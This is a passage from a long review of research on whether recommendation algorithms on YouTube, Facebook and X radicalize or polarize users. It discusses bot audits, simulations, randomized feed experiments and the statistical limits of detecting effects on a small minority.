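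and the recommender counts as moderating. Yet in this example it is responsible for the whole increase of 0.16. The subtraction attributes that increase to the man's preference because it had already happened when the experiment began. A replay of Caleb Cain's history from 2016 might have given the same result, even though a recommendation had first drawn him in.

Researchers who study recommender systems knew of this problem well before the bot experiment. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes simulations in which a platform learns people's tastes from behaviour that its own recommendations have already influenced. Users' behaviour became more alike, but the users were no better off. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, criticize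 studies that treat people's behaviour as their preferences. They propose measuring a loop in which engagement affects what a platform shows, what it shows affects what people think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. The bot experiment measures the first step of this loop well but leaves out the second, because the control bot replays choices that a person has already made.

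Researchers have tried to separate the two influences. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, which the bot researchers cite, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) showed that, under certain assumptions, one can use a single table of ratings to estimate which items a system had recommended and which reflect a user's own taste. This could help identify a video someone watched only because the site suggested it. It would help less with the man in the example, who by now likes the channels and looks for them himself.

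Earlier recommendations can also have a lasting effect without changing anyone's taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose. Users remained more engaged after it ended, and the evidence suggests the recommender had adapted to their responses. To the extent that such effects show up in the 60 replayed videos, they influence every bot's recommendations and so don't count as preference, whereas a change in the person affects only the control bot's path.

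The control path isn't free of current recommendations either. The paper's abstract describes the missing counterfactual as what a user would have viewed "in the absence of algorithmic recommendations", but the people in the panel were using ordinary YouTube, which had presumably recommended some of the videos in their histories. The experiment therefore compares a person who chooses among recommendations, subscriptions, search results and outside links with a bot that takes whatever the recommender offers.

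Suppose a viewer always clicks on the most extreme of the 30 videos in the sidebar. The random sidebar bot will rarely pick that video, so the viewer's path will be far more partisan than the bot's, and the estimate will attribute the difference to the viewer's preference. But the viewer could only click on the video because YouTube had recommended it. Arvind Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that "the algorithm" and "users' natural behavior" are a false choice, and that rabbit holes, if they exist, come from the interaction of the two. If he is right, the algorithm and the viewer produce part of the gap together, and subtraction can't divide that part correctly between them.

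"Moderate" may also just mean less political. *Political content and news are polarized but other content is not*, a study of about a million visits to YouTube videos by 1,874 American adults, found the pattern in its title. A bot therefore moves toward zero whether it leaves far-right commentary for fishing videos or for centrist news. It sees fewer far-right videos in both cases, which matters, but it gets a different view of politics only if it switches to centrist news.

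The experiment provides much less evidence about ordinary viewers, who were the critics' original concern, because it included only 32 centrist histories. If one centrist in 100 were susceptible to a rabbit hole, a sample of 32 would have only about a 28% chance of including at least one such person, and the average would hide that person anyway.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues list several limits of their study. The most important is that their results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes, since nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system. The histories leave out phone use. Because the study scores whole channels, a host's interview with a senator gets the same score as that host's most extreme monologue. The histories also end in December 2022, while the team ran the experiment in early 2023, so some of the control bots may have been replaying videos from the midterm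 election campaign while the other bots got recommendations from a quieter political season. This would widen the gap between the two groups.

To fit several months of viewing into two or three days, the bots watched each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes. The researchers doubt that this mattered, but can't rule it out. If YouTube's system treats a short view as a sign of weak interest, the bots would have gotten less partisan recommendations than the people they imitated. The bots also had a history of only 60 videos, while a real account may have years of viewing. The second experiment suggests that the short history matters little for the sidebar but does matter for the homepage, where the estimated moderation was largest.

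The experiment is still good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, as applied to the current tastes of heavy viewers on the post-2019 site. If YouTube in 2023 had been pushing people with far-right histories toward ever more extreme videos, the bots that followed its recommendations should have ended up at least as far right as the people did. Instead, they ended up less far right.

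### A simulation of the paradox

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the study of comment histories, also worked on the bot experiment. He, Veselovsky and West had earlier proposed an explanation for the conflict between audits and panels in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023). They asked why the algorithm doesn't drive the viewing of extreme videos if, as the audits suggest, it favours them, and built a simulation in which a single recommender produces both results.

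The simulation has 600 users, lined up from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 center, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each user has a fixed utility for each video, a number for how much the user likes it. Center videos appeal to a wide range of users, while far-right videos appeal strongly to a few users at one end of the line and hardly at all to anyone else. This niche appeal is the only property of extreme videos that matters in the model. The researchers point out that videos about Japanese carpentry might behave the same way.

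The recommender can't see the utilities. It knows only who has watched what, and scores video *j* for user *i* by looking at the ten users with the most similar histories:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k \cos(i,k)\, s_{kj}}{\sum_k \cos(i,k)}$$

Here $s_{kj}$ is 1 if the similar user *k* has watched the video and 0 if not. The similarity cos(*i*,*k*) is the number of videos both users have watched, divided by the square root of the product of how many each has watched. The score is therefore the share of similar users who watched the video, weighted by similarity. In each round, the site offers a user 20 videos that the user hasn't watched yet. In one version, the user picks one at random, as a sock puppet that just follows recommendations would. In the other, the user picks a video with probability proportional to its utility.

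A much smaller example shows why this matters. Suppose three people have used a site. Two watched the mainstream videos A, B and C, and the third watched A and two niche videos, X and Y. A newcomer who has watched only A is equally similar to all three. Since one of the three watched X and Y, each scores 1/3. The site shows the newcomer all four remaining videos.

If the newcomer picks X, the similarity to the niche fan rises to 2/√6, or 0.82, while the similarity to each of the others is 1/√6, or 0.41. The score of the other niche video becomes

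$$\frac{0.82}{0.82 + 0.41 + 0.41} = 0.50$$

If the newcomer picks B instead, the two mainstream viewers become the closer match, and both niche videos fall to

$$\frac{0.41}{0.41 + 0.82 + 0.82} = 0.20$$

Now compare a newcomer who clicks at random with one who likes each mainstream video ten times as much as each niche one:

| | Clicks at random | Chooses by utility |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking a niche video | 50% | 9% |
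| Score of a niche video before the click | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average score of a remaining niche video after the click | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Both columns use the same formula, but niche videos rise slightly for the user who follows recommendations blindly and fall for the user who chooses what to watch. Each click on a niche video makes a user look more like its fans, who have watched other niche videos. A user who ignores such videos looks less and less like those fans.

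The full simulation shows the same pattern. When users clicked at random, they saw more and more far-left and far-right videos no matter where they started. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. When users chose by utility, those who started in the center rarely saw or picked videos from either extreme.

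To decide whether the recommender amplifies a topic, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues needed a baseline. They used relative utility, the share of a user's viewing that the topic would get if the user chose from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility:

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\text{total utility to user } i \text{ of the videos on topic } q}{\text{total utility to user } i \text{ of all videos}}$$

In the small example, a newcomer who has watched A and B and chooses freely among C, X and Y has a 2 in 12 (17%) chance of picking a niche video. If the site has room for only two videos and shows C and X, the chance falls to 1 in 11 (9%), so the site "deamplifies" niche videos for this person. In the simulation, no group of users who chose by utility watched extreme videos more than the videos' relative utility predicts. The researchers suggest that fans who can't find enough of these videos through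 recommendations turn to subscriptions and other websites, which is where the panel studies found most of the traffic.

This baseline favors the recommender because it assumes that, without recommendations, people would know every video in the catalogue and how much they would like it. On YouTube, a man who would like white nationalist videos may never have heard of the channels that make them. If recommendations raise his viewing of them from nothing to nearly his relative utility, the model counts the topic as deamplified, although he wouldn't have watched any of it otherwise. Munger and Phillips thought that a recommender matters mainly by matching viewers with videos in this way.

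### What an existence proof establishes

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their paper to an existence proof, a mathematical argument that something with certain properties exists. They tested one set of parameters, and say their aim was to find a possible explanation rather than to model YouTube realistically. The simulation still shows that the audits and the panels can both be right, because the same recommender can lead bots that follow its recommendations toward niche videos and lead most people away from them. The extreme recommendations that the bots found are therefore not enough to show that the panels missed something, nor is the low traffic in the panels enough to show that the bots' results are an artifact.

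The model doesn't establish that this happens on YouTube. Many other models could produce the same two findings, including one in which recommendations have large effects on a few people. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) points out that researchers can formalize an effect in many ways, and argues for checking such models against data from deployed systems. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), another simulation study, also stresses how much modelling choices affect the outcome.

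Some available data fit the simulation badly. In the model, an eighth of all videos are far-right, so the 13% that far-right users see at the first step is about what a random draw would give them. In Chen's panel, alternative and extremist videos made up a far larger share of the recommendations beside extremist videos than of all views. The categories differ, but YouTube seems much better than the simulated recommender at serving this audience. It is therefore doubtful that fans on YouTube itself look elsewhere because recommendations don't meet their demand.

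The bot experiment doesn't fully match the simulation either. In the simulation, blindly following recommendations leads users who start on the far right to more far-right videos, but the experiment's bots with far-right histories moved toward the center when they blindly followed YouTube's recommendations. The simulation may describe Haroon's puppets better than it describes those bots, which had realistic histories with plenty of non-political videos. YouTube's measures against borderline videos could also explain some of the difference, since the simulated recommender has none.

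### When preferences can move

The utilities in the simulation never change. A centrist who watches 20 far-right videos in a row likes the twenty-first as much as the first. Nobody can be radicalized in such a model, so it can't be evidence that recommendations don't radicalize people. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a useful next step would be models in which the recommender shapes preferences.

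One such model already existed. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), a team from Harvard and Facebook, assumed that people come to like a video slightly more if the system already scores it as a good match, and slightly less if it scores it as a bad one. Formally, the user's true chance of liking a video differs from the system's prediction by

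$$\pi - \sigma(s) = \gamma \cdot \alpha \cdot r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2}$$

where *s* is the video's score, σ(*s*) is the predicted chance of a like, γ is the user's susceptibility and α is a factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The function *r* is small for videos about which the user has no opinion or a very firm one, and largest in between.

For a video with a score of 0.5 and a user with γ = 0.1, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is about 66%. Over many such videos, the system records more likes than it predicted and raises its estimate, which makes it recommend similar videos more often. The true chance of a like then exceeds the new estimate too. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that under mild conditions the estimate and the user's true tastes never settle into a stable balance. In expectation, the system's estimate of those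 tastes grows stronger at every step, even when videos of that kind are rare.

This is also only an existence proof, and its conclusion is close to its assumption. In the formula, true preferences are always a little further than the prediction in whichever direction the prediction points, so it's not surprising that they keep moving that way. The team also ran a large experiment on a real video recommender at Facebook, in which showing people less potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2%. This suggests that platforms can cut such content without losing engagement, but it doesn't show that anyone's taste had drifted.

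Viewers' tastes may also be fixed but partly unknown to them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns what she likes only by trying things, while a provider decides what she gets to try. If the provider keeps offering similar things, she may never discover that she would have preferred something else. On this account, a man who watches mostly far-right commentary may always have had a taste for it, along with an equally strong taste for history lectures that he never discovered because YouTube didn't recommend them. The recommendations would have changed what he watched without changing his preferences.

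All of these models could produce a viewer who now seeks out far-right videos, so we can't tell the models apart from a log of that viewer's choices. Better bots won't solve this either. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes accounts run by language models, which choose what to watch based on a prompt that describes the user's traits and views. Unlike a replayed history, such an agent can respond to what the platform offers, but the prompt fixes how it behaves, much as the utilities do in Horta Ribeiro's simulation.

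The models differ in what they predict would happen if a platform changed someone's recommendations for a few months and then changed them back. A person with fixed and fully known tastes should return to their old choices, while a person whose tastes had drifted, or who had discovered new ones, should not. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign different recommendations to real people and then track what they choose and believe.

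## Do recommendations change beliefs? Experiments on YouTube, Facebook and X

Researchers have randomly assigned different recommendations to real people on a copy of YouTube, on YouTube itself, and on Facebook, Instagram and X. In most of these experiments, the change affected what people saw or watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Two experiments on X found small effects on attitudes.

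### A working copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, because outsiders can't alter YouTube's own recommender. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between June 2021 and May 2024, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage.

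In the first three experiments, each participant began with a video that argued for one side. Liberals and conservatives began with their own side, and moderates with a side chosen at random. Participants then picked their next video from four recommendations, up to four times. A "balanced" recommender offered two videos from each side, while a "slanted" one offered three that agreed with the last video watched and one that disagreed. People watched for 23 minutes on average. They answered questions about the policy a week beforehand and again right afterward, and the team averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

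Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who began with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

Slanted recommendations hardly changed attitudes. They had a detectable effect on policy views in only two cases, both in the third experiment. Conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had begun with a conservative video became more conservative by 0.05. The experiments had an 80% chance of detecting effects of 0.02 to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved up one level on every five-point question.

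That is a sensitive test of attitudes, but the slanted recommender changed people's viewing less than its name suggests. It followed the last video watched, so a viewer who picked one video from the other side then got three more from that side. For someone who clicks at random, the chance that the *k*th choice agrees with the opening video is

$$p_k = 0.75\,p_{k-1} + 0.25\,(1 - p_{k-1}), \qquad p_0 = 1$$

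This gives 75%, 63%, 56% and 53% for the four choices, an average of 62%, compared with 50% for balanced recommendations. Over four choices, the slanted recommender therefore replaced only about half a video per person.

The opening video had a larger effect on moderates' attitudes, two or three times the smallest effect of recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. But under the slanted recommender, starting with a conservative video instead of a liberal one switches the opening video and nearly one of the four that follow, or about two videos in total. If every switched video has the same effect, switching half a video should have about a quarter of the effect of switching two. That would be only half to three quarters of what the experiments could reliably detect, so they might well have missed it even though the videos were persuading people.

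The fourth experiment avoids this problem. In it, 1,032 people watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Moderates moved slightly toward whichever side they watched, but the increasingly extreme series had no detectable extra effect on anyone's views. This is a good, direct test of whether a rabbit hole changes beliefs about the minimum wage, but the result may not hold for white nationalism, a topic Liu and colleagues avoided for ethical reasons.

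They also anticipated the objection that 23 minutes is too short. They reviewed a decade of experiments in the journal that published theirs and found that the median exposure to persuasive material was 101 seconds. Many of those studies still found strong effects. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single session can't change minds at all, but it doesn't address changes that take years.

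Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of watching for months or years, effects on a small and highly susceptible group, or stronger effects from earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm. The YouTube recommendations they used also weren't based on anyone's viewing history. They still argue in the paper's abstract that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarize people. The experiments make it unlikely that an evening of one-sided recommendations noticeably changes the average viewer's opinion on a familiar issue.

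### Changing the recommendations on real accounts

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed the recommendations people saw on YouTube itself. A browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes, and YouTube responded as if the person had watched them. The videos came from outlets that experts rated as reliable and not strongly partisan.

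YouGov recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for the experiment, which ran from November 2022 to January 2023. The analysis covers the 1,188 who watched enough videos. For two weeks, the extension played hidden news videos for 430 of them and showed another 422 a banner about the benefits of following the news. The other 336 used YouTube as usual.

In the group that got the hidden videos, news rose from 7.9% to 16.4% of recommendations and from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos people watched. In the group that used YouTube as usual, news fell slightly on both measures. The banner had no detectable effect. Because the hidden videos were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence that recommendations affect what people watch than any panel study provides. But it concerns mainstream news, and people may be less willing to follow recommendations for extremist videos. The team found no change in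 how much people watched radical or conspiracy channels.

The extension stopped playing news after two weeks but kept recording for a third week. News made up 8.7% of what people watched that week, almost twice the original share. But YouTube's recommendations hadn't returned to what they were before, and 19.0% of what it suggested was still news. So the experiment can't show whether the participants had come to like news more or were still watching what the site offered.

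Yu and colleagues also found that watching more news was unrelated to political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, hostility toward the other party and support for democratic norms. The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the one about viewing. Their models relate these outcomes to how much news each person watched, adjusting for assigned group. That gives up most of the benefit of random assignment, because people who choose to watch a lot of news differ from those who don't. The treatment was also mild, at about one extra news video per day for two weeks.

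Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, started instead with people whose views had become more extreme and then looked at what they had been watching. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about issues such as abortion, immigration and vaccines. They asked whether people would support groups that break the law or use violence for their side, which is much closer to radicalization than most outcomes in this literature.

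The study labeled 158 people, or 14.4%, as more extreme after a year because their scores rose by more than one standard deviation above the average change. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people always exceed that cutoff, so the 14.4% isn't a rate of radicalization. Each person answered questions about two issues, and the researchers used whichever score had risen more. Picking the larger of two changes makes the average change positive even if everyone's answers vary at random, so the views of some of the 158 may not have changed.

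Only 52 of them had watched at least 50 videos during the year. Compared with 286 people whose views had stayed about the same, they watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. Chandio and Nithyanand report these differences as statistically significant, but their tests treated thousands of videos drawn from each group's histories as independent, which overstates how certain a result from 52 people can be. The level of anger in what the 52 watched also fell during the year, and was 31% lower in the last quarter than in the first. That is hard to reconcile with steady radicalization. It could fit a change early in the year, but with only two surveys there is no way to know when anyone changed. The data also don't include recommendations, so they can't show whether YouTube led anyone to the angrier videos.

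### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 American election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let academics experiment on its users' feeds. Nearly 200,000 people volunteered, according to *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, two of the experiments tested how the ranking of posts affects attitudes.

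The first, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for a random group of users on each platform. These users spent much less time on the sites. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers detected no decrease in polarization on political issues, although a decrease was one hypothesis, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

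The second study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), covered 23,377 Facebook users. For a random group, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. Posts from these sources fell to 36.2% of what the group saw, compared with 53.7% for everyone else. The team had named eight attitudes in advance, including ideological extremity and affective polarization, which means warmth toward one's own party and dislike of the other. None changed detectably, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

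This changed the feed a lot but removed few explicitly political posts. Such posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw, and about 55% of them came from like-minded sources. Cutting those like-minded political posts by a third removes roughly one post in every 80. The researchers argue that other posts also carry political cues, which is why they reduced all posts from these sources, but posts such as holiday photos probably do little to maintain anyone's party loyalty. Most of the replacement posts came from sources that leaned neither way, so users got few opposing views in return.

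A year later, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) questioned the first experiment's comparison of Facebook's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the original paper didn't mention them. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that began on election day. They argued that the emergency changes might explain much of the gap reported in the original paper, which found such content 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

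A rough calculation suggests that they might explain about half. Suppose that the changes reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed alone. Without them, the ratio between the two feeds would have been

$$\frac{1 - 0.409}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.78$$

and the algorithmic feed would still have had 22% less untrustworthy content. The true difference was probably larger, since the experiment had been running for 40 days by election day. But the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, so this is only a guide.

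The criticism also affects the result on attitudes, but less. If Meta's emergency ranking was milder than its ordinary one, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that was less harmful than usual. The experiment on like-minded sources ran on the same dates and has the same problem.

Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Courthouse News that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers, but the project's evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it a model, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, so its current feed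 may differ considerably from the one in either experiment.

### Two experiments on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that didn't need the platform's permission. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 users and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as the pages loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and a post with at least four counted as hostile.

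The team ran two experiments at the same time. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a random group and cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day for a random group and raised their exposure by 23%. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unaltered for the first three to provide a baseline.

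Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% range 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both ranges come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two effects went in opposite directions, as the team had expected.

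Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted a month. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they were scrolling but not in the final survey.

The experiments show that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents. They don't measure the effect of X's own algorithm, because both groups in each experiment used it and the researchers altered its output for one group.

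Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm itself. In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Before the study, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm off and of switching it on.

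| Effect of the switch, in standard deviations | Algorithm on | Algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes on policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

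Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes, while switching it on had a significant effect on all but the last. For example, 25.2% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, and less than half as many posts from news organizations.

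These results conflict less with the Facebook experiments than they seem to, partly because the studies differ in how small an effect they could detect. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on hostility between the parties. The effects they did find, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, are about as large as the smallest that Nyhan's team could rule out. Piccardi's result may be similar in size. If feelings toward the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, a change of 2.11 degrees is roughly 0.1 standard deviations, which the Facebook experiment could have missed.

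### Why switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects

If people's attitudes depended only on their current feed, switching the algorithm off should have undone the effect of switching it on. Write *Y*(past, present) for the average attitude of people with a given past and present feed, where A is algorithmic and C is chronological. The two experiments on X measured

$$\text{on} = Y(C, A) - Y(C, C), \qquad \text{off} = Y(A, C) - Y(A, A)$$

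If the past feed makes no difference, switching the algorithm off has an equal and opposite effect to switching it on, so the combined measure should have fallen by 0.12 when the algorithm was switched off. It didn't fall at all. If the past feed has a lasting effect, *Y*(A, C) can stay close to *Y*(A, A), and switching the algorithm off can have almost no effect even though the algorithm has changed people's views.

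Gauthier and colleagues found that the list of accounts a person follows could play this role. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who discovers an activist through the algorithm and follows that account will keep seeing its posts in a chronological feed. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts they followed.

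YouTube subscriptions could work the same way. In Chen's panel, most views of extremist channels came from subscribers. If YouTube had switched off recommendations during the study, most of this viewing might well have continued, even if earlier recommendations had led people to subscribe. Beliefs can also outlast the recommendations that produced them, so a man persuaded by a video that an election was stolen may go on believing it after his recommendations change.

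Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, since leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

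The explanation isn't proven. The people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than the others, and they may have been easier to influence for some unmeasured reason. Adjusting for the measured differences left the results unchanged. Many of them had probably also used the algorithmic feed at some point, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of using it for the first time. Nobody in this study switched feeds twice; a cleaner test would move people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and later move a random half of them back.

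If past feeds do have lasting effects, the Meta experiments tested something narrower than their headlines suggested. Their participants were existing users, many of whom had presumably had algorithmic feeds for years. The experiments measured what three months of a different feed does to such people, which is useful to a regulator considering requiring one, but they didn't measure what the earlier years had done. Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, said in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. The possible reasons they gave included that the experiment was too short and that the platforms had already been around for so long.

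### What an average can hide

All of these experiments compare averages, while the most worrying version of the claim about YouTube is about a few people. Suppose that recommendations shift 1% of viewers by one standard deviation, which is a large change for a political attitude, and leave everyone else alone. The average then moves by only

$$\delta = 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01 \text{ standard deviations}$$

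Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.0001} \approx 157{,}000$$

people, or 314,000 in total. That is about 35 times as many as Liu's team recruited, and well over the total for the whole Meta project. Liu and colleagues reported trouble finding even the participants they had, because so few people in online survey pools will sit through a long video session.

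Surveying people beforehand reduces the required sample, because researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of *r*, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*². In Chen's panel, racial resentment had a correlation of 0.92 over about two years. For an outcome that stable, 24,000 people per group would be enough, which is still more than the whole sample in the experiment on like-minded sources.

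The published null results therefore don't rule out large effects on a minority. Nyhan's team ruled out average effects of 0.12 standard deviations, but if 11% of participants had changed by a full standard deviation and the rest hadn't changed at all, the average would have moved by only 0.11. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States at the time, and 11% of them is about 25 million people. In Liu's first three experiments, the analysis covered 6,044 people. If 60 of them had moved from the middle of the scale to one end, the average would have moved by 0.005, a quarter of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. An average can also stay the same because some people move toward an opinion while others move away from it.

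The null results are evidence against large effects on most people and against moderate effects on a substantial share of them, but they are almost no evidence for or against large effects on one person in 100. They are equally compatible with such a minority existing and with the algorithm affecting nobody.

Studying that person requires a different kind of experiment, such as one that finds the susceptible group first. Suppose that everyone who would change belongs to an identifiable 5% of the population, perhaps people who score high on hostile sexism and already watch some of the milder channels. Within that group, one person in five would change, and the average would move by 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment would need only about 390 people in each arm to detect this. Finding them would require screening about 16,000 people with a short survey, which is feasible.

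It is hard to know which people recommendations affect most. Liu and colleagues found no sign that age, political interest, education or heavy use of YouTube made people more responsive. But a sample barely large enough to estimate the average effect is too small for most comparisons between subgroups. Gauthier's team found hints that the algorithm affected Republicans and independents more than Democrats, but had too few participants to test this reliably.

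The other approach is to count a rare outcome directly. Suppose 0.5% of people would subscribe to an extremist channel during a study anyway, and recommendations raise this to 1.5%. About 1,550 people per group would be enough to detect the difference, because so few people in the control group subscribe that an increase of one percentage point stands out. Survey questions about extreme views lose much of this advantage, since some people give extreme answers carelessly or as a joke. If 5% of the control group gave an extreme answer and the treatment raised this to 6%, the study would need about 8,200 people per group. Records of what people do are therefore more useful here than surveys, though subscribing to a channel doesn't prove that someone shares its views.

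Ethics limits both approaches. Researchers can't knowingly send white nationalist videos to the people most likely to be converted by them. They can reduce such recommendations for a random group, but if past exposure has lasting effects, a reduction may change nothing in people who have used the site for years. New users don't have that history, so a platform could give a random half of its new accounts a recommender that avoids extreme videos, give the rest the ordinary one, and compare what the two groups watch and believe a year or two later. No one would get worse recommendations than the site already gives everyone.

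## Why the studies disagree

By 2022, a simple count of studies on YouTube and extremism favoured the critics. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) found seven studies of whether recommendations open paths to extremist videos, and six implicated the recommender. One of the six was a report by Chen's team for the Anti-Defamation League. But a later paper from the same project, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022), concluded that YouTube was not sending people down rabbit holes in 2020, and sceptics now cite it as some of their best evidence.

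In its early report, the team stressed that people who watch extremist videos get recommendations for more of them. In its later paper, it stressed that people who don't subscribe to such channels rarely follow a recommendation to one. The team hadn't changed its mind. Both findings are true because they have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, defined by whose outcome is measured, what it is compared with, and over what period.

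Much of the conflict among the main YouTube studies disappears when they are sorted by what each one estimates. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) followed recommendations through the months when YouTube was changing them. The last column of the table gives the step in the critics' argument that each study bears on: (1) the objective favours extreme videos, (2) the system recommends them to real users, (3) people who weren't seeking them watch them, (4) watching changes beliefs, and (5) the changed beliefs lead to harm.

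| Study | What the researchers measured | In whom | Compared with | Period | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, comments | Later comments on Alt-right videos | People who comment | Commenters on mainstream media | 2006–2018 | 3 |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, map | Chance that random clicks reach the Alt-right | Simulated user with no history | Other starting points | May–July 2019 | 2 |
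| Ledwich and Zaitsev | Net flow of recommendations between groups of channels | Browser with no history | Each channel's share of views | Late 2019 | 2 |
| Faddoul and colleagues | Share of recommendations that go to conspiracy videos | Browser with no history | Earlier months | October 2018–February 2020 | 2 |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2021 | Far-right viewing and how people reached it | 309,813 Americans on desktop computers | Other political videos and other websites | 2016–2019 | 3 |
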